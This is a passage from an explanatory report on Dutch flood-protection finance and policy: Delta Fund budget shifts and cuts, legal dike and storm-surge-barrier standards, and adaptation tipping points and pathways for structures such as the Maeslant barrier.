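When costs rise faster than the budget, the fund covers the difference with uncommitted investment money that could otherwise pay for new works. For 2027, the ministry moved €71.4 million of this money to maintenance to cover excessive price increases. It moved another €33.4 million to maintenance to cover setbacks, including the damage after a ship hit the weir at Borgharen on the Meuse.

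### Money moved between years

Cash shifts between years are easy to mistake for cuts. In spring 2026, for example, the ministry moved €225 million from the Delta Fund's 2027 budget to 2026 because the dike programme had gone well.

Projects tend to run late, so a plan that exactly matches the budget usually leaves some cash unspent. The ministry therefore plans more work than it can pay for in a given year, which it calls over-programming, and in spring 2025 it increased the excess as a trial. The Flood Protection Programme then improved its performance and spent its full budget. The fund closed 2025 with a deficit of €159.6 million, which the carry-over rule charged to 2026. After the ministry had also updated its plans, the work scheduled for 2026 exceeded the available cash by €491 million. The €225 million from 2027 reduced this to €266 million.

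Suspicious members of parliament asked whether it was realistic to take the money from 2027, and how cutting that year's flood-protection budget by €260 million fitted with the plan to speed up the dikes. The minister replied that after the shift the whole fund would have €2.1 billion in both 2026 and 2027. He was right that no money had left the fund, and the shift kept work going in 2026. But the 2027 budget loses its extra room, and the ministry still has to work off the remaining €266 million. Earlier shifts had moved money into later years instead, and the ministry listed these and the withheld indexation among the reasons the budgets no longer fitted the plans.

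A cancelled project at the Afsluitdijk, the long dam that closes off the IJsselmeer, is a better example of the fund protecting money. The ministry had planned to renovate the old discharge sluices, but it found that renovation would not cope with a higher sea level, judged the construction risks too great, and cancelled the project. The project's €152.8 million went back to the free investment money in the same fund. In an ordinary budget, money from a cancelled project is an obvious target for the Ministry of Finance. However, the money is not reserved for the Afsluitdijk. The sluices still need a successor, and the minister promised only to consider, when the time comes, whether the free investment money can cover it.

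The clearest direct cut in the spring amendment came from the coalition agreement of the new Jetten cabinet, presented on 30 January 2026, which requires savings on the government's own organisation. The fund's share rises from €1.8 million in 2027 to €22.8 million a year from 2030. The total by 2039 is about €245 million, just under 1% of the fund. Cutting staff who plan and supervise the works is easy because the effects appear slowly, but this cut is smaller than the loss from several years without indexation would be.

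### The shortfall to 2050

In November 2026 the province of Zuid-Holland asked the state for more money for flood protection. According to Omroep Archipel's report, the measures up to 2050 will cost an estimated €40 billion and €28 billion is available, which leaves a shortfall of €12 billion. The estimate has gone down and up again in two years (billions of euros; the amount available in 2024 follows by subtraction):

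| Date | Needed | Available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 41 | 28 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 38 | 29 | 9 |
| November 2026 | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The €13 billion that Verdaas connected with the dikes was the 2024 estimate of the shortfall for the whole Delta Programme, so adding it to the €12 billion would count the same shortfall twice. New insights into the condition of the dikes caused most of the increase in the shortfall. The ministry first estimated that about 2,000 kilometres of dike needed strengthening, at a higher price than before.

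Over the following year, the ministry and the dike managers reviewed the figures together and reduced the length to about 1,590 kilometres, about 1,400 of which still needed work. This better estimate of the work cut the shortfall to €9 billion without any added money.

The rise to €12 billion probably reflects the new cost estimate that the programme makes every six years, since in the years between it only adjusts the old one for inflation. All three figures are uncertain. In 2024 the estimated shortfall ranged from €4 billion to €22 billion. In November 2026, the Flood Protection Programme alone was expected to need between €14 billion and €23 billion. If the total of €40 billion uses the middle of that range, the shortfall could be from about €7.5 billion to €16.5 billion.

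The €28 billion is also different from the €27.3 billion in the fund's budget, which covers everything the fund pays for until 2039, including maintenance. The €28 billion appears to replace the programme's own figure of €29 billion, which covers only the Delta Programme, runs to 2050 and includes what the fund has spent since 2015. Two much larger figures have also circulated, but they include other infrastructure and so don't measure the Delta Fund's shortfall precisely. Rijksoverheid's *Beperkte mogelijkheden om te investeren in infrastructuur* (2026) put Rijkswaterstaat's maintenance shortfall at €34.5 billion for roads, waterways and the water system together. In March, Flakkee Nieuws' *Onderhoud Haringvlietbrug onzeker door financiële tekorten* (2026) reported a combined shortfall of €80 billion in the Delta Fund and the Mobility Fund, the equivalent fund for roads and rail.

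The most urgent part of the gap is €2.5 billion for dikes between 2030 and 2036. The water boards offered to pay up to half, €1.25 billion, and asked the state to match it. In its 2026 budget the cabinet reserved €1 billion. Verdaas welcomed this as a sign that the cabinet understood the urgency, but pointed out that the money came from room in the fund that he had already counted as available to the programme. It therefore speeds up work on the dikes without reducing the total shortfall. In a written answer archived by the parliamentary monitoring service 1848, the ministry said it would not decide until 2030, when a different cabinet may well be in office, whether the dikes need additional money to meet their legal deadline of 2050.

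Verdaas also warned that it is getting harder to carry out the projects at the planned speed, so an extra €12 billion would not by itself get the dikes built. But contractors have little reason to train engineers or reserve construction capacity, both of which take years, unless they know the work will be funded.

### The call for 2% of GDP

In September 2026 Verdaas called for spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), which cites the broadcaster NOS. In its own announcement, *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), the Delta Programme warned that governments, businesses and residents all have to do more.

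The Delta Fund makes up less than a fifth of the roughly €11 billion the country now spends on water. Most of the public money comes from the water boards, municipalities and provinces. Doubling the fund alone would supply about €2 billion of the extra €11 billion. The rest would have to come from a much larger state contribution or from regional taxes, and IamExpat notes that the water boards are already struggling with growing deficits. Setting spending as a share of GDP would help a long-term programme because the budget would grow with the economy, which partly solves the indexation problem, but the cabinet would still have to keep to it.

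On Budget Day the cabinet responded with extra money for infrastructure upkeep and regional transport. On 16 October Karremans and his state secretary divided it up, allocating an extra €18 billion to maintain and renew roads, bridges, railways and waterworks. Blik op Nieuws' *Mega investering van 18 miljard euro voor onderhoud en vernieuwing*, which reproduces the ministry's announcement, lists the pumping station at IJmuiden among the works that will benefit. The station was one of the commissioner's main requests and is estimated to cost €1.4 to €2.3 billion.

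The cabinet met only part of the request. The ministry said its choices would give certainty for eight years. Spread evenly over that period, the €18 billion comes to about €2.25 billion a year for everything, including trains. Even if all of it went to water, it would cover only a fifth of the increase Verdaas wanted. The announcement contains no commitment to 2% of GDP and states that the Mobility Fund and the Delta Fund are too small for all the plans.

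### What the October 2026 decisions did to the fund

Most of the postponed projects were unrelated to the Delta Fund. The ministry scored planned construction projects in the Mobility Fund, mainly roads, railways and shipping routes, and paused those it could not pay for or carry out. According to Nieuws.nl, Karremans promised that the paused projects would resume later.

The same decision did, however, reduce spending on drought and water quality. Karremans explained that these were mostly regional projects to which the state had been adding money, and that the water boards would now be responsible for them. The size of the cut is less certain. Krapuul's *Op droogtemaatregelen moet maar weer bezuinigd worden*, a critical blog post, quotes a report by the news site nu.nl that almost €300 million was cut from the freshwater part of the Delta Programme to help pay for bridges, roads and other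 infrastructure. The 2026 budget held only €167 million for freshwater investment up to 2039, so if the nu.nl figure is right, some of the money must have come from reserves or been added later. Eikelboom (2026), in *Karremans haalt pot geld leeg voor herstel rivier- en deltanatuur*, reported that the minister had also emptied the budget for restoring nature in rivers and coastal waters. That budget is probably part of the Delta Fund too.

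If the money does go to road bridges, the cabinet will be using a weakness in the law. Article 7.22d doesn't allow the Delta Fund to pay for road bridge repairs, but the cabinet can lower its contribution to that fund and raise its contribution to the Mobility Fund. If the money goes to sluices or pumping stations instead, it can stay in the Delta Fund, because maintaining the state's waterworks is one of the fund's purposes. In both cases the freshwater projects lose the money and the cabinet stays within the law.

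The minister's choice is defensible, because a new drought scheme is poor value if an old barrier fails to close. Many Dutch waterworks date from the 1950s to the 1970s and are wearing out, and in 2025 two of the six storm surge barriers did not meet their legal requirements, according to Rijkswaterstaat's top adviser on flood protection in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. But the timing was awkward. Six weeks earlier, the national audit office had found in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) that almost three-quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from the 2015–2021 phase had run late, and that the delays were raising their cost. The country had also just had a summer drought, which the credit insurer Allianz estimated had cost the economy €9.2 billion.

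At the end of October, the heads of twelve water boards argued in Welingelichte Kringen's *Dijkgraven willen meer investeringen in beschikbaarheid zoetwater* that doing nothing saves no money and only postpones a growing bill. They have a financial interest, since they will have to pay for what the state no longer does, but the audit office, which has no such interest, had reached much the same conclusion about delay.

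Members of the House said in a debate on water on 23 November that the freshwater cut worried them, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Kamer bezorgd over bezuiniging op zoet water* (2026). They can still act on it, because the ministry will work the October choices into the budgets only in the spring of 2027, and the House has to vote on the fund's budget then.

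## Legal flood standards and the duty to act when a dike falls short

The law does not fix the size of the Delta Fund, but since 2017 it has set a numerical safety standard for each primary flood defence (a dike, dune, dam or barrier that holds back the sea, the main rivers or the large lakes). The owner, usually a water board or Rijkswaterstaat, must meet that standard. These standards are the closest the Dutch system comes to a binding trigger, meaning a measured value at which an agreed response must begin.

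### How a chance of death becomes a dike standard

The previous standards required a dike to withstand a high water level that occurs once in 1,250 to once in 10,000 years, depending on what lay behind the dike. But a dike can also fail at a lower water level, for example when water seeps underneath and carries the soil away. By 2014, when Kuijken proposed the new standards, experts considered such failures the larger risk, according to Dutch Water Sector. The new standards therefore limit the yearly probability of a flood, whatever causes it.

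The calculation starts from one resident. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026), a letter to the House of 27 January 2026, Tieman described the "basic protection level". Nobody may have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood, after allowing for the possibility of reaching a safe, dry place in time. As a formula:

P × (1 − E) × M ≤ 0.00001

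*P* is the yearly probability of a flood, *E* is the share of residents who get out in time, and *M* is the share of those left behind who die.

Suppose 25% of residents evacuate and 1% of the rest die. A resident's chance of dying in a flood is then 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075, so *P* can be at most 0.00001 / 0.0075, or about 1 in 750 a year. The law sets standards in steps (1 in 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on), so this area's standard would probably be 1 in 1,000.

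If 75% of residents could leave in time, a standard of 1 in 250 would be enough. If only 25% leave but just 0.1% of the others die, because the water is shallow or rises slowly, the standard would be 1 in 75. The standard therefore depends heavily on the evacuation rate and the death rate among those who stay, neither of which can be measured until there is a flood.

With a limit of 1 in 750 a year, a person who lives to eighty has about a 10% chance of experiencing a flood, but only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of dying in one. That 10% chance is one reason the basic level is only a minimum. The standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people at once, do great economic damage or knock out infrastructure of national importance.

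The standards also allow for the growth in population and wealth expected by 2050, so a dike can fall short of its standard and still be adequate for the people behind it today.

### Two values for each section of dike

The primary defences have 237 sections, including 22 front-line barriers, such as the Afsluitdijk, which have water on both sides and protect other dikes. The law normally sets two values for each section. The lower limit is the highest allowed yearly probability of flooding (or of failure, for a front-line barrier). The signalling value is stricter, usually by one step, so a dike that is ageing or facing higher water crosses it first. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), there is still enough time to improve the defence at that point. For example, section 228, which was added to the legal list (Staatscourant, 2025), has a lower limit of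 1 in 1,000 and a signalling value of 1 in 3,000.

Both values are still part of current law, under different names. According to *Oplegger WBI 2017 onder de Omgevingswet*, a guide to the change from Aan de slag met de Omgevingswet, the lower limit became the *omgevingswaarde* (environmental value) and the signalling value became the *signaleringsparameter*. On 1 January 2024 the numbers moved from the Water Act to a decree under the Environment and Planning Act, so a cabinet can now amend them without passing a new act.

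A ministerial regulation in Staatscourant (2022) requires owners to monitor both the signalling value and the lower limit through a prescribed assessment. A section that has crossed only its signalling value still complies with the law, and its owner is supposed to use the remaining time to prepare. Once a section crosses its lower limit, it no longer meets the standard, and the owner's duty of care requires whatever will restore it. IPLO's *Kader zorgplicht primaire keringen 2024*, published by the government's information desk on environmental law, lists management, maintenance, assessment and reinforcement as ways to do this.

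The faster a dike deteriorates, the less warning the signalling value gives. If the two values differ by a factor of three, a flood probability that grows by 5% a year takes about 22 years to get from one to the other, and one that grows by 10% a year takes between 11 and 12 years. The warning is useful only if it is longer than the lead time, which is the time from the decision to respond until the response works.

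Many dikes never had this warning period because they were already too weak for the new standards when those standards took effect, as the 2014 proposal had predicted for large areas. The law therefore gave owners until 1 January 2050 to meet them, and before that date a dike below its lower limit counts as work still to be done. For most of the weak dikes, the law currently imposes a deadline. The trigger becomes important only for dikes that meet the standard and later decline.

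### From a rejected dike to a strengthened one

According to IPLO's *Draaiboek LBO-2*, the handbook for the current assessment round, each owner monitors its own sections continuously. Parliament receives the results of a formal assessment every twelve years. The first round under the new standards ran from 2017 to 2022, and the second runs from 2023 to 2035.

An owner that finds its dike below standard can bring it into the Flood Protection Programme, which takes the projects with the largest risks first. The programme subsidises exploration, detailed planning and construction separately, and an owner gets money for the next phase only after finishing the previous one. This protects the programme from paying for a badly prepared dike, but it can leave an owner stuck between phases while still legally required to strengthen the dike.

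The state and the water boards share the cost. The boards pay their part jointly, so a board with strong dikes helps pay for one with weak dikes. Tieman's letter described this solidarity as central to the arrangement. It also causes friction, because a dike owner that spends mostly other people's money has less reason to be frugal. Tieman acknowledged that the programme's incentives for efficiency did not always work, and in January 2026 the partners agreed to divide the risks differently and to settle more at the start of each project.

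The previous programme gives an idea of the lead time. It covered dikes that had failed the audits of 2001 and 2006, and their owners likewise had to take measures and could apply for a subsidy. Rijkswaterstaat was still reporting on the programme in March 2026, about twenty years after the later audit, when it published its twenty-ninth progress report, *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma-2 29e Voortgangsrapportage* (2026).

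### What the first round found

In the first round, the owners named the sections that needed strengthening. A section can be many kilometres long but have only a few weak stretches. The later cost estimates used a total of 1,400 kilometres, which counts only the weak stretches. Rijksoverheid's *Beleid rond waterveiligheid werkt goed, in 2025 aan de slag met aandachtspunten* (2025) noted that this total could change again once individual projects start.

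The length of dike that falls short of its standard is a poor measure of how many people are in danger. Many sections have a standard stricter than the basic protection level, so they can fall short of their standard and still give residents basic protection. The 2026 Deltaprogramma reported that 80% of residents already had the basic level in 2020.

In its *Waterveiligheidsrapportage 2024*, HDSR, the water board for the area around Utrecht, reported that only 27% of its primary flood defences met the national standard on 1 January 2025. But it considered the present flood risk limited, given today's population and the emergency measures it had prepared. It plans to finish strengthening its dike along the Lek, a branch of the Rhine, in 2030, two decades early.

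The programme as a whole is much slower. By January 2026, after ten years, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres met the standard, an average of 23 kilometres a year. The other 1,170 kilometres must meet it within 24 years, which requires 49 kilometres a year, about twice the average so far. If 1,400 kilometres still remain, as the previous year's figures suggested, the required pace is 58 kilometres a year.

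In November 2025 the ministry told the Tweede Kamer that dike reinforcement was generally on schedule for 2050, but that progress and efficiency needed attention. Two months later Tieman wrote that costs were rising faster than inflation and that the programme sometimes missed its milestones.

The number of kilometres finished so far doesn't show that dike reinforcement is on schedule, but the ministry has some reason for optimism. Preparation takes years, so a programme finishes few kilometres in its first decade, and projects now in preparation will raise the yearly total.

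### Changing the standard instead of the dike

A dike that fails its standard can pass if the standard changes. The law requires a review of the standards every twelve years, and the first one found no reason for change in the great majority of sections. It identified 36 where the ministry could consider a change. In January 2026 Tieman announced that he intended to relax several of them, mainly on the Wadden Islands in the north. These are the proposals for the islands and the river Waal, expressed as yearly probabilities:

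| Place and section | Standard | Proposal | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiermonnikoog 1-1, 1-2 | 1:1,000 | 1:100 | Most of the reinforcement lapses |
| Ameland 2-2 | 1:1,000 | 1:300 | None now, newly strengthened |
| Terschelling 3-1 | 1:3,000 | 1:100 | Possibly less work |
| Terschelling 3-2 | 1:1,000 | 1:300 | Possibly less work |
| Vlieland 4-1 | 1:300 | 1:100 | None now, newly strengthened |
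| Texel 5-1 | 1:1,000 | 1:300 | Possibly less work |
| Texel 5-2 | 1:3,000 | 1:1,000 | Possibly less work |
| Waal 43-5, 43-6 | 1:10,000 | 1:3,000 | None now, strengthened or in progress |

The basic protection level stays the same, but the estimated consequences of a flood have changed. The original calculation assumed that few people on the islands would reach safety in time, but later studies found enough places to shelter. Newer simulations also showed that floods in some areas would be less deadly than previously estimated. If the basic protection level alone determined the standard on Schiermonnikoog, the change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 means that a resident's estimated chance of dying if a flood occurs has fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

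Administrators in the north wanted a separate standard for the islands. Tieman refused, arguing that the method must be the same everywhere and that the country cannot afford unnecessary reinforcement when other dikes urgently need strengthening. The water boards accepted the method, though they would have liked to be involved earlier and worried about explaining it to residents.

His argument is sound but incomplete. A standard based on a wrong estimate wastes money, and a review that could never relax anything would be pointless. But every change to a dike standard in the letter is a relaxation, and the letter came during a financial shortfall, when the ministry had an obvious interest in needing fewer dikes. The programme had already put the Schiermonnikoog project on hold while the standard was under discussion, which in practice suspended the duty to strengthen that dike before the law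 changed. The best safeguard is that the research institute Deltares did the technical analyses and the ministry sent them to Parliament, so outsiders can check whether the estimates justify the change.

### The storm surge barriers

Front-line barriers need a different calculation because their failure does not necessarily cause a flood. It sends higher water against the dikes behind them, which may hold. When the government set the standards in 2017, it aimed to keep a barrier's effect on the flood probability of those dikes to at most 10%. Rijkswaterstaat gives the rule as:

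P(barrier fails) ≤ P(max) / (10 × P(flood if barrier fails))

*P(max)* is the flood probability allowed for the dikes behind the barrier. If that is 1 in 1,000 a year and one barrier failure in five would lead to a flood, the barrier may fail at most once in 2,000 years. Barriers and dikes have separate standards mainly to keep their owners' responsibilities apart. Otherwise, the work a water board has to do on its dikes would depend on how well Rijkswaterstaat looks after the barrier in front.

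The separation works only if the barrier meets its standard. The calculations for the dikes behind the barrier assume that it will not collapse. If the barrier is more likely to fail than assumed, the calculations underestimate the water levels and waves those dikes will face, and a good assessment result for the dikes can be meaningless.

Some movable barriers have a second requirement, a maximum chance of failing to close when needed. For the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam, it is 1 in 100 closures. The yearly risk therefore depends on how often the barrier has to close. If it has to close once in ten years, it will fail to do so about once in a thousand years at that limit. If a higher sea requires a closure every year, it will fail about once a century. A more reliable barrier can also justify a lower standard for the dikes behind it. A decree of September 2025 tightened the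 requirement for the barrier on the Hollandsche IJssel from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,500, and Tieman gave the barrier's greater reliability as one reason for relaxing the standard of one such dike.

Nobody can confirm such numbers by watching the Maeslant barrier. It closes once a year for a full test, most recently in September 2026 according to WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*. It dates from 1997, so it has had at most about thirty of these tests. A barrier that failed one time in twenty would still have about a 21% chance of passing all thirty. Engineers therefore have to calculate whether a barrier complies by analysing its parts, software and crew.

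By that calculation, two of the six barriers missed their legal requirements in 2025. Rijkswaterstaat adviser Harold van Waveren, who told EenVandaag about them, blamed a backlog in management and maintenance but did not name the two barriers. Rijkswaterstaat had also rated the condition of the barriers as *matig*, or mediocre, for the first time. The opinion weekly Wynia's Week ran the headline *Oosterscheldekering voldoet niet meer aan veiligheidseisen* ("Oosterschelde barrier no longer meets safety requirements"), but that is weak evidence that this barrier is one of the two.

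The faults are ordinary ones. Depending on the barrier, the power supply, machinery or electrical systems have reached the end of their life. So has the software that closes the Maeslant barrier's gates automatically. In September the minister sent Parliament an outside review of the project to replace that software, archived in 1848.nl's *Resultaten Onderzoek Adviescollege ICT-toetsing naar vervanging BESW (Bediening- en Besturingssysteem Waterweg)* (2026).

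### When money or staff are missing

Rijkswaterstaat first responded by compensating for the defect in the two barriers. Van Waveren said that it had made many technical improvements since the report, was monitoring the barriers more closely, and had taken extra staffing measures. If the software fails, he said, operators can bypass it and close the barrier by hand. He insisted that the country was still safe.

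He may well be right, because there are dikes behind the barriers and a very severe storm is unlikely in any one winter. But he works for the owner. Closing a barrier by hand during a storm also requires trained people in the right place, and such measures tend to become permanent. Rijkswaterstaat had already relied on them in its report on 2024. In the letter with the next edition, in 1848.nl's *Staat van de Infrastructuur Rijkswaterstaat en ProRail 2025* (2026), the minister wrote that they were needed more and more often to control safety risks.

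According to Metro's *Rekenkamer* (2026), the national audit office found that the ministry had signs as early as 1997 that it was spending too little on maintenance, while for decades it gave priority to new construction. Postponed maintenance has more than doubled since 2016. Overdue maintenance, where a structure no longer meets safety standards, has also grown.

The legal standard did not prevent maintenance from being postponed, probably because it limits the dike's failure probability and leaves yearly maintenance to the owner. Each postponed repair saves money immediately and raises that probability only slightly, so the dike is officially found to fall short of the standard long after the repairs were put off.

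The law does not automatically release money when a standard is missed. The owner has a duty to act, but Parliament still has to vote the budget. For the storm surge barriers, different parts of the same ministry own the barriers, set the standards and manage the fund. In January 2025 the government acknowledged the state's legal responsibility to help pay for the dikes and promised that financial problems would not delay the work. The water boards could hold the minister to this promise, but it came with no budget.

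In an earlier round of savings, the ministry planned smaller cuts for its operational staff than for its core department. In November 2025 it told the House that the core department would lose 9.7% of its running costs from 2029, against 2.5% for the other parts, including Rijkswaterstaat. It also planned to replace about 60 hired workers at Rijkswaterstaat with its own employees. Clearing a backlog still requires extra engineers, which a smaller cut does not provide.

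Three provinces have dropped a common deadline of 2030 for regional dikes, which run along canals and smaller waters and have provincial standards, and agreed separate dates for each area. Blik op nieuws' *Aanpak voor veilige waterkeringen in een veranderend klimaat* reports that the provinces cited scarcity and problems in carrying out the work. The water boards must inspect every regional dike at least once between 2025 and 2036 and report each year, and the provinces say the safety requirements are no lower. This is a sensible way to manage a backlog, but it shows how easily a fixed date becomes negotiable when enough owners are going to miss it. The national date of 2050 has held so far, but it has not yet been tested in this way.

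The standards seem to have influenced spending without determining it. They make it possible to calculate how many kilometres of dike fall short and what fixing them would cost, and the water boards used such figures when they asked the state to match their €1.25 billion. In October 2026 the cabinet put maintenance and safety ahead of new construction when it divided the extra €18 billion. The bad news about the barriers came out in the same weeks, but bridges were failing too, so the legal breach was at most one of several reasons for that choice.

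People calling for action have less to appeal to where the law sets no numerical standard. The decree limits the chance that certain barriers fail to close, but not the chance that they fail to open, which matters just as much for sluices that discharge river water to sea. The old discharge sluices in the Afsluitdijk are an example. Tieman wrote that the country needs a quick decision on new sluices to control the level of the IJsselmeer from 2035 onwards, but left that decision to the next cabinet.

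## Adaptation tipping points and the mapping of future choices

A legal standard sets how safe a dike must be, and an assessment determines whether it meets that standard. A minister who wants to postpone a project such as the new sluices for the IJsselmeer also needs to know how many more years the present approach will be adequate. Dutch researchers developed a method for estimating this around 2008, and the Delta Programme based its long-term planning on it.

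### Starting from the objective

In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) started with an objective of Dutch water policy and asked how much the climate would have to change before the current way of managing water could no longer meet it. That amount of change is the adaptation tipping point. They then used climate scenarios to estimate when it might be reached. Most studies of climate change instead start with a scenario and work out its effects on rivers, groundwater and farms.

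The approach came out of work that Deltares did for Rijkswaterstaat. *De klimaatbestendigheid van Nederland Waterland* (Jeuken, Kwadijk and van Waveren, 2008) presented interim results a month after the Deltacommissie reported.

Climate scientists revise their scenarios every few years, and a plan that starts from a scenario goes out of date when the scenario does. *A history of futures*, a review of scenario use in Dutch water policy, explains that if a plan starts from the objective, a new scenario changes only the expected date of the tipping point. Policymakers who worked with Kwadijk and colleagues also found a range of years easier to use than a percentage change in a climate variable.

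The term "adaptation tipping point" can mislead, because in climate science a tipping point usually means an abrupt and perhaps irreversible change in nature, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. An adaptation tipping point can arrive while the sea rises slowly and steadily, without any dramatic event. For example, a storm surge barrier may reach one when it has to close too often for shipping, even if it still works well as a barrier.

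In a guide for officials and consultants, Jeuken and te Linde (2011), in *Werken met knikpunten en adaptatiepaden*, divided the method into five steps:

1. Choose the area, the functions that matter there (safety, farming, shipping) and the climate effects they are sensitive to.
2. For each function, choose an indicator and the value at which it becomes unacceptable.
3. Calculate with models how much climate change brings the indicator to that value.
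4. Use the most extreme and the most moderate plausible scenario to find the earliest and latest year in which this could happen.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with extra measures, to see how long each one postpones the tipping point.

Jeuken and te Linde considered the second step the most fundamental and the most in need of discussion. For flooded streets, the indicator could be how often water stands in the street, with a limit of once in two years, though residents of one neighbourhood might insist on once in five years. The guide advises against using "available sewer capacity" as the indicator, because that choice means assuming the answer is a bigger sewer and ruling out green roofs before anyone has considered them.

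### What fails first

Kwadijk and colleagues applied the method to flood defence, drinking-water supply and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. They concluded that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the freshwater supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding.

Model calculations from about ten years later give a rough idea of the thresholds. They don't match the three original cases exactly, because the freshwater figure is for an inlet that mainly supplies farmland.

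| Objective | What stops working | Sea-level rise |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the land dry | Sluices can no longer drain all the surplus water of the IJsselmeer without pumps | Above 0.65 m |
| Fresh water in the west | The inlet at Gouda is shut for most of every summer half-year because the river is too salty | Above 1 m |
| An open and protected harbour | The Maeslant barrier closes about three times a year, against once in 15 years now | 1 m |

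Pumps can take over from the IJsselmeer sluices and engineers know how to raise a dike, so flood defence may not fail first, even though these figures might suggest it. The freshwater supply has a second weakness because it depends on how much water the rivers carry in summer. The Gouda inlet, which serves 1,100 square kilometres of low-lying land, already closes occasionally when low river flow coincides with a storm surge, and water managers then bring in water from further upstream. A series of dry summers could make such closures common long before the sea rises by a metre.

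Researchers were quite optimistic about flood safety at the time. Klijn, de Bruijn and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Netherlands’ Flood Risk Management Policy Under Global Change*, found that climate change would increase flood risk significantly until about 2050, but by less than economic growth would. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* cites this line of research to support the claim that the Netherlands could keep up its policy of dikes and sand for at least several centuries. Newer projections allow for much faster sea level rise, which makes that claim harder to defend.

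### How much time is left

If the sea rises at a constant rate, the time until the tipping point is the threshold *T* divided by the yearly rate *r*. At 5 millimetres a year, an objective that fails at 50 centimetres (500 millimetres) of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point in 500 / 5 = 100 years.

The government has to decide well before then. Jeuken and te Linde distinguish the tipping point from the decision moment, which comes earlier because officials need time to win support, plan and build. Subtracting the lead time *L* gives the slack, the number of years for which the decision can still wait:

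slack = *T* / *r* − *L*

With a lead time of 25 years, the results are:

| Rate of rise | Years until 50 cm | Slack | Rise by the latest decision date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 100 | 75 years | 37.5 cm |
| 10 mm a year | 50 | 25 years | 25 cm |
| 20 mm a year | 25 | 0 years | 0 cm |

Doubling the rate of sea level rise from 5 to 10 millimetres a year halves the time to the tipping point but removes two-thirds of the slack, because the lead time stays the same. At 20 millimetres a year, the government has to decide immediately, before the sea has risen at all. If the project takes 35 years instead of 25, it will finish ten years after the tipping point at that rate, and the objective will not be met during that decade even if the government decides immediately.

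The latest decision date is harder to estimate when sea level rise accelerates. Suppose the sea initially rises 5 millimetres a year and the rate increases by 0.2 millimetres each year. The rise reaches 50 centimetres after 50 years, so with a lead time of 25 years the latest decision date is year 25. By then the sea has risen only 19 centimetres. A planner who extrapolates the average rate so far, 7.5 millimetres a year, will expect the other 31 centimetres to take 42 years and wrongly conclude that the decision can wait another 17 years.

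Around 2020 the sea along the Dutch coast was rising by about 2 millimetres a year. A rise of 50 centimetres would take 250 years at that rate, which gives little reason for haste. The urgency depends on how soon and how much the rise accelerates.

### A pathway for the Maeslant barrier

An adaptation pathway extends the calculation to a sequence of measures, each taking over before the previous one reaches its tipping point. The Maeslant barrier is a simple example. It stands open so that ships can reach Rotterdam and closes when a storm pushes the water too high. Under the current closing rule, a higher sea means more closures.

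At the legal limit of one failure in 100 closures, safety would change roughly as follows:

| Sea-level rise | Storm closures | Failures to close at the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2020 | 1 in 15 years | 1 in 1,500 years |
| 1 m | 3 a year | 1 in 33 years |
| 1.5 m | 30 a year | 1 in 3 years |

Most of those failures would happen at moderately high water, when the dikes behind the barrier would probably hold. But each closure blocks the Rhine's route to the sea and stops ships, and crews get fewer calm periods for maintenance.

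To construct the pathway, planners first need a limit. If the government accepted no more than one storm closure a year, the barrier would pass that limit before the sea had risen by a metre, in about 2075 at the earliest under the scenarios the Delta Programme has used. Zijlstra (2023), in a Delft thesis on a proposed alternative, similarly expected a costly replacement after 2070.

The next step is to look for measures that postpone the tipping point. The obvious one is to let the water rise higher before the barrier closes. This immediately reduces the number of closures and needs little construction at the barrier itself, but water boards then have to strengthen the dikes further inland, and the neighbourhoods outside the dikes flood more often unless people build higher there.

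After that the barrier would have to be replaced, and the Delta Programme has considered two options. A new storm surge barrier would keep the shipping route open, but if the sea rose high enough, it would also have to close too often. A permanent dam with locks would end the problem of frequent closures, but ships would have to queue for the locks and the river water would need another way out. The Rhine and Meuse together carry about 2,500 cubic metres a second on average, almost ten times the capacity of the pumping station at IJmuiden. During floods they carry several times as much.

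Large coastal defences have typically taken about 30 years to plan and build. If the barrier reaches its limit in 2075, the government has to choose a successor by about 2045, or later if a higher closing level has bought extra years. The pathway then looks like this:

- From now on, Rijkswaterstaat maintains the barrier and studies both successors, while municipalities keep land free for wider dikes and for storing river water.
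- As closures approach the limit, water boards strengthen the dikes, and Rijkswaterstaat then raises the closing level.
- About 30 years before the higher closing level stops being enough, the cabinet chooses between a new barrier and a dam.
- The new structure opens before closures of the old one pass the limit again.

The first item costs much less than a barrier, but the later choices depend on it. If municipalities allow building on all the land that could store river water, the dam becomes much harder to choose, even though nobody has decided against it. ENW, a network of flood-safety experts that advises the ministry, therefore recommended that housing plans leave room for river water that cannot flow out while the barrier is closed.

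Jeuken and te Linde published an early pathway map for the Rotterdam region, which they described as purely illustrative. It included more radical options, such as removing the barriers and relying on very strong dikes, or adding barriers in the rivers and diverting the Lek. In the map, the length of each block shows how much sea-level rise a package of measures can handle, and grey areas mark the preparation time. Thin arrows mark where the government can switch from one course to another without writing off what it has already built, and thick arrows mark measures that shift the burden to another region. A simple list of measures would leave out the information in these arrows, which matters because starting with a small measure is sensible only if a switch remains possible later.

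The Dutch took the idea from the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which planned London's flood defences with a similar map. The Thames plan gives 2070 as a possible date for a new barrier if water levels rise by 90 centimetres by 2100, and includes options for a rise of up to 2.7 metres.

### Adaptive delta management

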